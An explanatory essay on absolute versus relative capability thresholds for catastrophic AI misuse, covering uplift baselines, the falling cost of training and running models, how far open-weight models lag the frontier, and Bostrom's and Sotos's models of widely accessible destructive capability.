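# Absolute and relative capability thresholds for catastrophic AI misuse

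## Absolute and relative thresholds

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a company or government treats an AI model as dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. The concern here is catastrophic misuse, such as using a model to make a biological weapon or black out a power grid. Suppose a model released this year can guide someone with no laboratory training through making a known virus, and no other model can. Two years later, far better models exist and this one is only average. Is it still as dangerous as it was?

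An absolute threshold sits at a fixed level of ability, whatever other models can do. A relative threshold depends on a model's distance from the frontier or from other available models. The two can disagree about whether an older model that can help someone make a deadly virus should still count as dangerous once better models exist. One argument for an absolute threshold is that the virus kills as many people as before, the instructions work as well as before, and more people can probably get hold of the model than on the day of its release. One argument for a relative threshold is that anyone who wants that kind of help may by now go to a better model, and the people who guard against epidemics have better models too.

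The frontier means the most capable AI models that exist at a given time, so the models in it change. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses a British government definition that once referred to "today's most advanced models". A later version omitted the word "today's", which lets the frontier move as models improve. The paper's examples were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra. None of them is still at the frontier, although their capabilities have not declined.

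### Two meanings of "relative"

Writers often conflate two meanings of "relative". A model can be compared with the best AI models of the day, or with whatever an attacker could use instead, such as a textbook, a search engine or an older model.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses two baselines for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. It argues that an open model adds little risk if it only replicates what attackers can already get cheaply and easily elsewhere. But its rule compares each release with the best closed models, whose parameters the developers keep to themselves. Releases that exceed those models call for the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. Releases level with them call for standard evaluation protocols and shared safety guidance. The framework considers simplified evaluation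 and self-governance enough for releases well below them.

The rule does not follow from the argument if attackers cannot misuse the best closed models. For example, the strongest model might run only on its developer's servers, behind filters that block requests about pathogens, while an open-weight model two years behind it has no working filters. The open model may then be the best help a would-be bioterrorist can get, even though it is far below the frontier. Conversely, if even the best models add nothing to a good textbook, the leading model gives an attacker no additional help.

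The standard measure for comparing a model with the attacker's existing tools is uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when they use the model, relative to a baseline without it. Researchers estimate uplift with controlled trials in which one group works with the model and another works without it, then take the difference between their results (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). The result depends on who is in the groups. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares a harmful outcome to a gate at some height, and an actor's money, materials and expertise to a partly built ladder. A model adds a few rungs, which may get a trained expert through the gate but leave a novice far short of it.

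Uplift is always measured against a baseline, so a threshold stated in terms of uplift is absolute if that baseline stays fixed. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) separate a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. A competitor's release cannot shift a threshold measured from the pre-AI baseline, so that threshold is absolute. A threshold measured from a post-AI baseline is relative, because every strong release raises the baseline for the next one. Published wording often doesn't specify which baseline applies. Amazon's safety framework counts uplift "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools", and Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that those tools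 might include other models.

The choice between absolute and relative thresholds matters a good deal over time. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline, as opposed to the total risk. If a company tolerates up to two percentage points of uplift from any one release, and ten successive releases each raise a novice's chance of success by one point over the previous model, every release passes, but the novice's chance rises by ten points in total. Alaga and Chen warn that each model can look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers do not share a baseline, which makes the rise harder to notice.

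A frozen baseline can become outdated. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body supported by several large developers, objects that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, and a baseline set in 2023 does not account for those changes. This is a fair reason to revise the baseline sometimes, but not to revise it merely because another company has released a dangerous model.

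### Computation, capability and risk

A rule also has to specify which quantity its threshold applies to. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three: the computation used to train a model, the model's capabilities, and the risk that follows from them. Even if one of these is held constant, the others can change.

| What the rule fixes | What the threshold looks like | What can still move |
|---|---|---|
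| Training computation | A number of FLOP (one FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step) | Capability, as developers get more out of the same computation |
| Capability | A harmful task that the model can do or help a person do | Risk, as users multiply or defences change |
| Risk | A probability and a severity of harm | The level of capability that keeps risk within the limit |

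Training computation appeals to legislators because it is easy to measure and developers can forecast it before training begins, but it is a poor guide to danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability, so the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year.

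Risk is the closest measure to what people care about and the hardest to estimate. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues give an example of an AI counterpart, which would limit how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a stated amount of economic damage. They do not think current risk estimates are reliable enough to apply such a limit directly. They recommend that companies choose a tolerable risk, trace the routes by which a model could lead to harm, find the capability at which the risk would pass the limit, and use that capability to trigger safeguards. Such a capability threshold is a stand-in for a limit on risk, and it rests on assumptions about how many people will try to cause harm and what stands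 in their way. In 2024 they found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and gave little attention to how likely that was.

Company rules already differ on this point. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyberattack thresholds that two leading developers published in 2025. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what the model can do, such as automate a whole operation against reasonably hardened targets. Google DeepMind's depends on additional expected harm at severe scale. The same model can therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

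### Two tests

To find out whether the level or the lead matters in a particular case, it helps to break the danger into parts. For each route to harm, Anterola and colleagues use a simple product:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The model's contribution is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. If a hundred people a year attempt a harmful task, and one would succeed without the model but five would succeed with it, the model accounts for four extra successes a year.

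**The frontier test.** Hold the model and its users fixed, and let the frontier advance. Does the danger fall?

In the example, stronger models come out, but the same hundred people keep using the old one. None of the three factors changes, so there are still five successes a year, four of them because of the model. The danger falls only if the newer models lower one of the factors, most likely by improving defence. If defenders use the newer models to block methods that people learn from the old one, its users' chance of success might drop from five in a hundred to two.

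How much help of this sort to expect depends on the offence-defence balance, or how easily a defender with similar or better means can stop an attack. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, are hopeful about cybersecurity, because advanced models could find software weaknesses before weaker models can exploit them. They think biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker, even against a defender with superior models. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, has heard the claim that only the frontier matters because frontier models can defend against all less capable ones. She grants that such defence can work to some extent in some cases, and treats it as one part of a wider defence programme.

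The danger can also appear to fall because the baseline has changed. Suppose a newer model would give the same hundred people a 20% chance of success. Against a baseline that includes the newer model, the old one adds nothing, yet its users still succeed five times a year. The comparison is useful for deciding whether to withdraw the old model, since withdrawal will prevent few attacks if every attacker can already get the newer one and use it for harm. But it does not measure how much danger there is. The test holds the users fixed to keep these two questions separate.

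It also holds the model and the software around it fixed, which is a simplification. Toner suggests that new techniques might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. An ageing open-weight model could then become more dangerous in absolute terms even as it falls further behind newer models.

In some activities, success depends on being ahead of rivals. Pilz and colleagues mention trading and law, where models may compete directly and a small advantage can bring outsized rewards. A trading model that beats every rival this year may earn nothing once the rivals improve. Making a known virus is not competitive in this way, unless progress by defenders makes it so.

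**The access test.** Hold the frontier fixed, and let more people obtain the model. Does the danger rise?

If the number of attempts doubles to two hundred, the extra successes double from four to eight. Anterola and colleagues include access in their calculation as a multiplier. It equals one when the public can use a model through the developer's servers and is lower when the developer restricts who may use it. It can exceed one for open weights, because anyone who downloads a model can copy it, retrain it, remove its safeguards and build it into automated tools. These values are Anterola and colleagues' illustrative judgements, and nobody has yet confirmed them by measurement. Access can also grow without any new release, because reaching a given level of performance costs less each year.

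When a single success would be catastrophic, the relevant measure of risk is the probability of at least one success. If *n* independent attempts each succeed with probability *p*, this is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in a thousand, the probability is about 10 per cent for a hundred attempts and about 63 per cent for a thousand. A model whose risk seems tolerable when few people have access can therefore become too dangerous as access widens, even if its capabilities stay the same.

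More users do not always mean more attackers. Koessler and colleagues list the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors as separate factors in risk. If a capability is useful only to someone with a well-equipped laboratory, a million new downloads may lead to very few additional serious attempts at misuse.

A government may also prefer a relative rule because of limits on what it can enforce. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controls set at an absolute level would in time reach a growing number of small actors, perhaps even individual citizens, and that this would be both impractical and undesirable. Controls based on relative performance may stay feasible for longer. But a model that is no longer covered because others have overtaken it may be as dangerous as before, so the paper calls for society to prepare for the capabilities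 that will spread despite the controls.

### What "absolute" leaves open

An absolute threshold doesn't change when other models improve, but it may change when the world's defences improve. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given degree of spread, and the measures they describe correspond closely to the factors in the product above. Some measures reduce the number of attempts, for example by keeping materials out of reach or making punishment more credible. Others reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds, such as training a company's staff to recognise fraudulent emails. Repair plans and spare capacity in critical infrastructure reduce the harm from a successful attack.

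In the invented example, suppose the authorities will tolerate one extra success a year. The model causes four, which is well over the limit. Now suppose suppliers begin to screen their customers, which stops three out of four attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, with or without the model's help. Successes fall from 1 to 0.25 a year without the model, and from 5 to 1.25 with it. The model now causes one extra success a year, which is within the limit, although its abilities are the same and the calculation does not involve any other model. The authorities would have good grounds to raise the capability threshold, and equally good grounds to lower it again if the screening lapsed.

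Absolute thresholds can change, as relative ones do, but for different reasons. A relative threshold can rise on the day a stronger model comes out, whereas an absolute threshold should rise only once a defence is in place, such as when suppliers are screening orders or the power company has installed the patch. A stronger model may shorten the time this takes, but people still have to put the defence in place.

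## How a fixed capability gets cheaper

While people put a defence in place, the capability they are defending against gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues built a simple model of this process, starting from well-known falls in cost. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021, a nearly fourfold fall each year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computation to train in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to have reached the same performance for a tenth of the price, a fall of a little over threefold each year.

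Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe made much the same argument about data in 2020, when they asked what happens as AI systems need fewer examples to learn a task. Pilz and colleagues later applied it to the money developers spend on computation for training.

### From money to performance

The cost model has two steps. A developer spends *i* dollars on training. The price performance of the hardware, *f*ₕ, determines how many operations *b* that money buys:

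*b* = *f*ₕ(*i*)

The efficiency of the algorithms, *f*ₐ, determines the performance *p* that the developer gets out of those operations:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*b*) = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Performance here means a direct measurement, such as the share of images a classifier labels correctly or how well a language model predicts the next word. A capability is what the AI can do in the world with that performance. Pilz and colleagues assume that an AI gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a given level, *p*ₓ. In practice, *p*ₓ may be unknown in advance. Performance rises fairly smoothly with computation, but a capability such as adding three-digit numbers can appear quite suddenly.

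Both functions improve over time. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or increased by a factor of 1.4 a year. Between 2012 and 2022, the computation needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet halved every nine months, or fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. The two gains multiply, so the cost of reaching that accuracy should fall by a factor of about 3.6 a year, which is roughly consistent with the fall from $1,000 to $5.

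Now write *f*ₕ′ and *f*ₐ′ for next year's hardware and algorithms. For any budget *i*, next year's hardware supplies more operations and next year's algorithms get more out of them. As long as extra computation improves performance, it follows that

*f*ₐ′(*f*ₕ′(*i*)) > *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

The performance effect is this inequality with the budget held fixed. A given budget buys higher performance over time, so the largest spenders move ahead. The access effect comes from holding performance fixed at *p*ₓ instead. If a budget only just reaches *p*ₓ this year, it will overshoot next year, so a smaller one will be enough. Reaching a given level of performance therefore costs less over time, and more actors can reach it.

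On a graph of performance against spending, both effects come from a single curve shifting up and to the left. An absolute threshold is a horizontal line at *p*ₓ. The frontier is the curve's height at the largest budget, and it rises every year while the threshold stays fixed.

### Three developers reach Capability X

Pilz and colleagues consider three kinds of actor. A large investor spends heavily to advance the frontier. A secondary actor, perhaps a company that builds AI tools into its products, can afford serious training runs but doesn't try to lead. The third is an individual or a small research group. Their paper gives no budgets, so suppose the three have fixed budgets of $100 million, $1 million and $10,000.

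At first, Capability X costs more than $100 million and nobody has it. Hardware and algorithms improve until the cost drops to $100 million, and the large investor becomes the first to train a model with it. The two smaller actors can also train better models than before, but theirs still fall short of *p*ₓ. When the cost reaches $1 million, the secondary actor can train a model with Capability X, and at $10,000 the individual can.

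By then everyone has X, while the large investor is far past it and may have found a more demanding Capability Y. A relative threshold that follows the frontier would already have stopped covering models with X. But if one person with X can cause a catastrophe, the last of the three arrivals, when everyone gets X, may be the most dangerous.

Pilz and colleagues consider the period between the first developer reaching X and others reaching it very important. While only a few developers have X, governments can learn about it from them and prepare. Those developers could also agree to pause, but the pause becomes harder to maintain as the access effect lets others reach X, because they would have to join too.

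Some small, specialised models take little compute to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a thousandth as much as GPT-3. If a model like that had a dangerous capability, a small laboratory might be the first to discover it. Pilz and colleagues still expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models.

### Performance ceilings

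The large investor stays ahead only if performance can still improve. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra spending has barely improved their accuracy since. A performance ceiling like this weakens the performance effect but not the access effect, so smaller actors keep catching up with the leader.

Some ceilings are technical, because the available data contain no more information about the task. Others are practical, as when a voice-controlled device needs to recognise only twenty commands and so gains nothing from a larger vocabulary, even though the underlying speech model could keep improving. Diminishing returns have a similar but milder effect.

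RedMonk (2026), a software industry analyst firm, gives a recent example from GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. In July 2023, a small open-weight Llama model with 7 billion parameters scored 15%. By spring 2024, the leading open and closed models had effectively solved the test, and the best scores later settled around 96%. In May 2026, a Granite model with 8 billion parameters scored 93%. Small models have come within a few points of the leading models, which had almost no room left to improve on this test, though they kept improving on harder problems. But someone who only wants help with grade-school mathematics now has little reason to pay for the best model.

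The same reasoning may apply to misuse. Help with following a known procedure has a practical ceiling, because instructions that are complete, correct and suited to the reader can't get much better. Once cheap models reach that ceiling, a model's distance from the frontier is a poor guide to how much it can help. Defenders also gain less from having better models when there is a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues note that large investors could still afford to run far more copies of a model than an attacker could, which helps where defence depends on volume, such as scanning large amounts of software for flaws.

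### Where the assumptions fail

The story of the three actors rests on three simplifications, and Pilz and colleagues relax each of them later in the paper.

AI budgets have grown over time. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out. Larger budgets widen the biggest investors' lead but do not delay smaller actors. If the cost of X falls threefold a year, an investor who multiplies its budget by ten reaches X about 2.1 years sooner, while an individual whose budget is unchanged reaches it on the same date as before. Only a few actors then have the capability for longer, because the first of them reach it earlier.

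Developers also don't all share the same algorithms. OpenAI published the architecture, data and methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips, which their own teams can probably use for less than outside customers pay. Each actor therefore has its own *f*ₐ and *f*ₕ, and costs may fall more slowly for those who have to wait for leaks or rediscover a method. However, secrecy has been far from complete. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) describes three techniques that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced with its V3 model. V3 was the best open pretrained model of its time and was trained with a tenth of the computation used for the next best, Llama 3.

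Most people who use AI have never trained a model, so it is unrealistic to assume that actors have only the models they train themselves. This is the assumption that matters most for misuse. People send requests to a developer's servers, where the developer can charge them, filter their questions and cut them off, or they download an open-weight model and run it without those controls. A state or a well-organised criminal group might also steal a model's parameters. Each route lets someone with a tiny budget reach a given capability long before they could afford to train a model that has it.

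### How fast training gets cheaper

For those who do have to train a model, the wait depends on how quickly the computation needed for a given capability falls. Published estimates of the yearly reduction range from about threefold to about sixtyfold.

Ho and other researchers arrived at the figure of three in 2024, using language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured efficiency in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. In 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put results from many benchmarks on a single scale of capability and estimated a gain of about six times a year, higher than earlier work but broadly consistent with it. Their method treats a model's capability as

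*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *F* is the computation used in training, *k* is how much capability a developer gains by scaling up, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* from twelve models in the Llama families, then attributed to *b* whatever scaling could not explain. An improvement in *b* is worth as much as multiplying the computation by e^(Δ*b*/*k*), with natural logarithms. Because *k* sits in the exponent, a small error in it makes a large difference. For a given improvement in *b*, if the true *k* were a third lower, a gain of six times a year would become nearly fifteen.

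A more direct method gives much higher numbers. For each score on an index of ten benchmarks, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less training computation than any earlier model. Among models from 2023 to 2025, the computation needed to reach a given score fell by a median factor of about 16 a year across score levels, and by a weighted average factor of close to 60. For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model did better on the tests and took roughly a tenth of the computation to train, which corresponds to a fall by a factor of about 40 a year.

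The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The figure of three leaves out gains from later stages of training, which teach models to follow instructions and reason step by step and have improved a great deal since 2023. The higher figures measure catch-up, which is how much a developer saves when repeating what someone else has already done. A follower knows the goal is achievable and can train on the output of a stronger model, which is called distillation. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate.

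The highest numbers also need some discounting. Newer models often spend more computation while answering, and counting only training computation makes this shift look like a saving. Developers tune their models to popular benchmarks, and some test questions end up in training data. The data are also sparse. At one score level, the line begins with xAI's Grok 3, which took a very large amount of computation to train. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, a gap too large to come from a week's improvement in algorithms. Across score levels, the yearly fall in training computation ranges from 2 times to 30,000 times. Ho and colleagues' own direct comparison gave a range of 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, and they considered it less reliable than their main method.

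Catch-up is still the right quantity for the access effect, which depends on when the second or the hundredth developer can afford X by any means. A reasonable central guess is that the cost falls about 20-fold a year, although anything from 2-fold to 200-fold is plausible. The rate could be lower for a particular dangerous capability than for general ability, because a developer that blocks its model from answering questions about pathogens also prevents others from distilling those answers.

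### From 100 million dollars to one million

Suppose a capability first appears in a model that cost $100 million to train. If the cost falls by a factor *r* each year, the number of years until it reaches a lower sum is

*T* = ln(starting cost ÷ later cost) ÷ ln *r*

If the cost falls by a factor of three each year, it takes ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years to fall from $100 million to $1 million. The last column of the table extends the calculation to $10,000, the hypothetical budget of the individual described above.

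| Yearly fall in cost | Years until $1 million | Years until $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

These rates describe the amount of computation needed, and the price of computation is falling too. If chips keep delivering 1.4 times more computation per dollar each year, the wait for the $1 million model drops from 4.2 years to 3.2 at the slowest rate and from 1.1 to 1.0 at the fastest. The wait therefore depends much more on which rate is used than on the falling price of chips.

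The cost of one training run also leaves out much of what the first developer spent. Epoch AI's review of 2025 found that OpenAI used most of its computation in 2024 for experiments, and the rest for final training runs and serving customers. Later developers can skip many of those experiments if somebody publishes what worked. Otherwise, they may have to pay for failed experiments that the table doesn't include.

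Current estimates do not settle whether a government has four years to prepare or one. The rates also determine how quickly a law with a fixed FLOP threshold goes out of date.

### When the weights are public

All of this assumes that each new actor has to train a model. If the first developer publishes the parameters of its $100 million model, anyone who can run the model has Capability X that same day, whether the cost of training an equivalent falls by a factor of 3 or 60 a year. The developer can't reverse this decision, because other people already have copies.

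If the first developer keeps its parameters private, the wait lasts until someone else publishes an equally capable model. Epoch AI has measured this delay with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The time between the two dates averaged four months. Epoch AI had earlier found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

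The method favors open models because it counts one as having caught up if it could plausibly be as good, given the uncertainty in the scores. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the delay rose to six months. Open models also trailed by 8 points on average, which is about seven months of progress at the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds for the frontier since September 2024. In April 2026 Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6, slightly above the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2.

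Six months may underestimate how far open-weight models lag. They tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers have not seen. A comparison across seventeen benchmarks suggests a delay of roughly eight to ten months on the private ones, compared with four to six on the public ones. Leading companies also hold back some of their most capable models, and Epoch's index can only score models with enough public results. On cyber tasks, the delay is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's overview page, *Open-weight models*.

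The overall pattern is what Pilz and colleagues would predict. The leaders are 8 points ahead, slightly more than the 7 that Epoch found in 2025, and anyone can now use models at the level the leaders had reached some months earlier. Cheaper training explains only part of how quickly that level became available. Companies that can afford large training runs are also giving away the trained models, so individuals don't have to wait until they can afford the training themselves.

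### The price of running a model

Someone who doesn't need to train a model still has to pay to run it. Companies that run models for customers usually charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) instead calculates the cost of running a whole benchmark, by multiplying the number of tokens a model used by their price. The two measures can differ. If a new model costs a fifth as much per token but uses four times as many tokens to reach an answer, the price per token has fallen by 80% but the price of the answer has fallen by only 20%.

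Gundlach and colleagues gathered prices from April 2024 to late 2025 and modelled the logarithm of the price of running a benchmark as a function of the model's score and the date. This let them estimate how the price of a given score changed over time. They restricted the main analysis to models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. For these models, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and on a set of competition mathematics problems. The average rate of decline was similar on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, but with only 19 models the data were also consistent with no decline. When they included every model, prices fell about half as fast.

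Epoch had earlier found that the price per token fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues say their figure is lower because they counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, had many more models for each benchmark, and began in 2024, when the steepest early falls may have been over.

Some of the 5- to 10-fold annual fall in price comes from companies cutting their margins to compete, rather than from better technology. To exclude this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which should sell for little more than they cost to run because many companies can offer them. After also adjusting for falling hardware prices, they attributed a fall of about 3 times a year to better algorithms. On GPQA-Diamond, the price of reaching the highest scores fell by a factor of about 31 a year, against 1.7 for the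 lowest. If this holds more widely, the price of a capability falls fastest just after it appears, when defences are least ready.

The total cost of running a benchmark nevertheless stayed flat or rose, because people used the savings to run larger models that reason for longer. This is the performance effect applied to the cost of using a model. Getting the best answer available in any given year costs as much as ever, even though getting last year's answer costs much less.

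The trend in the price per completed task in 2026 is less clear. Epoch's newsletter reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, which could hold prices up, and recent figures could mean that the price per task has stopped falling. But *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports results compatible with either a rise or a fall. It estimates quality-adjusted price changes, much as statisticians do for computers, using each model's posted price multiplied by the tokens it uses on a fixed set of tasks.

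This is mostly due to the token counts. Two thirds of the observations are dated before July 2026 but use counts taken later. The series also covers only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest for their quality at some point between April 2025 and July 2026. These models matter most for access, and the paper acknowledges that its per-task data cannot test whether their prices are still falling. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that prices fell up to late 2025 therefore still stands, but no one has shown that they kept falling at that rate through 2026.

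The exact rate at which tokens get cheaper may not matter much for misuse, because anyone who can pay for a laboratory can pay for a few million tokens. Cheaper tokens matter more for attacks repeated thousands of times and for attackers with very little money.

### On one graphics card

An attacker may care more about privacy than about price. A company that hosts a model can keep records and refuse requests, but it can't do either if the model runs on the attacker's own computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card performed as well as the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. One such card, NVIDIA's RTX 5090, cost under $2,500.

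One of them, a 31-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 from July 2025, scored 53 on a general index of AI performance, while OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 52. On GPQA-Diamond, the small model scored 71% and o1 scored 75%. Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the delay in real use may be somewhat longer. Its page on open-weight models lists a newer figure for open models in general but none for gaming cards.

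Epoch's review of 2025 concluded that any capability appearing at the frontier is likely to be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year". That is a fair summary for general ability, but benchmark scores are weak evidence that a small model has a particular dangerous skill. Evaluators have to test the small model for that skill directly rather than rely on a test of the previous year's frontier model.

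Even if the true delay is twice as long, it is shorter than the wait for cheaper training. A capability that costs $100 million to train would have to become 40,000 times cheaper before anyone could train it for the price of that graphics card. This would take 9.6 years if the cost falls by a factor of 3 each year, and 2.6 years if it falls by a factor of 60.

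## A weapon anyone could build: Bostrom's thought experiment

Falling costs matter for catastrophic misuse only if a capability does more harm as more people get it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a clear case of such a capability in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of reactors and atomic bombs. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if Szilard had instead found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. He calls this "easy nukes".

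Szilard might have tried to keep the discovery secret, but he could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. A government could have closed the physics departments, but some of the banned students would have worked out the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. The government could have confiscated glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious would have destroyed many cities. In the real world, only nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had one.

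### What makes it catastrophic

Bostrom's argument depends on three facts about the world as well as on the weapon. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law. They also have no dependable way to solve global problems when their vital security interests are at stake. Finally, people's motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

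How easy a weapon must be to build before it could devastate civilisation depends on how much damage each one does. In one variation, five semi-skilled people need a year to build a single bulky bomb of a few kilotons, and Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. In another, the same team spends a year making a pathogen that can kill billions of people from a single release. One success is then enough, and he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Easy nukes could do that much damage because hundreds of people could each destroy a city without coordinating.

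An absolute threshold for a weapon like this therefore has to account for the effort needed to build it as well as the damage it can do. Better tools can turn a year's work for five people into a month's work for one, so a weapon that was below the threshold may cross it without becoming more powerful.

### A stronger bomb elsewhere

If a government built a hydrogen bomb a thousand times more powerful than the one made from glass and a battery, the homemade bomb would be far behind the best weapons of its day, and a relative threshold might no longer cover it. But the same people could still build it, it would work as often as before, and it would still destroy a city. The government's bomb would not protect anyone from the blast. A large arsenal may deter other states, but Bostrom argues that deterrence is inadequate against the apocalyptic residual, even if the police were certain to catch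 every attacker.

He says the world would stay vulnerable permanently unless someone developed an affordable way to stop nuclear explosions from causing unacceptable damage, or society lost the ability to make the bombs.

Easy nukes is the pure case of an absolute threshold partly because Bostrom designed it that way, with materials that are already everywhere and a weapon against which there may be no defence. Whether a particular AI capability resembles it depends on the offence-defence balance, which we can't learn from the thought experiment.

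### Counting the people who could act

The formula for independent attempts works for people too. If *N* people are able to carry out an attack, and each has an independent chance *p* of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N*)

The table uses *p* = 1 in 100,000.

| People able to act | Expected attacks a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
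|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

When *p* is small, the result depends almost entirely on the product *Np*. Making the weapon available to a hundred times as many people is as dangerous as making each person a hundred times more likely to use it.

For easy nukes, the expected number of attacks matters more than the chance of at least one, whereas a pathogen needs only one release to cause a catastrophe. A million people with *p* at 1 in 100,000 would destroy about ten cities a year. That would be horrific, but destroying several hundred cities would take decades.

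Once very many people have the weapon, making them less willing to use it has little effect on the chance of at least one attack. Halving *p* reduces the yearly chance from 9.5% to 4.9% with 10,000 people, but only from nearly 100% to 99.3% with a million. In a related estimate, Bostrom thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from weapons of this kind by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows in advance whether devastation would take one attacker or many thousands. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in each order of magnitude, halving the number of attackers covers only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is a tenth of a range of three or a twentieth of a range of six.

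### Sotos's model of survival

The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applied the same reasoning over longer periods. He wanted to know how long a civilisation lasts once many of its members can end it, partly to explain why astronomers have found no signs of others. His model has two parameters. *E* is the number of people, groups or states that control a means of ending civilisation, and *P* is the chance that each uses it in a given year. The chance that civilisation survives for *y* years is

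*C*(*y*) = (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*)

Setting this to one half gives a median survival time of about 0.7 ÷ (*E* × *P*) years.

To gauge *E*, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for publications on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more publications. He acknowledges that far fewer people were engineering organisms, but thinks a few innovations could quickly raise *E* to 10,000. If each of those people had a 1 in 10 million chance of acting each year, the median survival time would be 700 years, but the risk would reach 1% after ten years. If *E* were a million, *P* would have to be below one in a billion to keep the risk under 1% over ten years, which Sotos suspects human nature makes impossible.

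These figures hold *E* constant. If *E* grows by 1% a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190 under Sotos's formula for growth. If *E* doubled every year, as it might for a while when a capability becomes cheap, the same formula would reduce the 600 years to just under nine. By then *E* would be about 400 times as large as at the start, so such growth couldn't continue for long.

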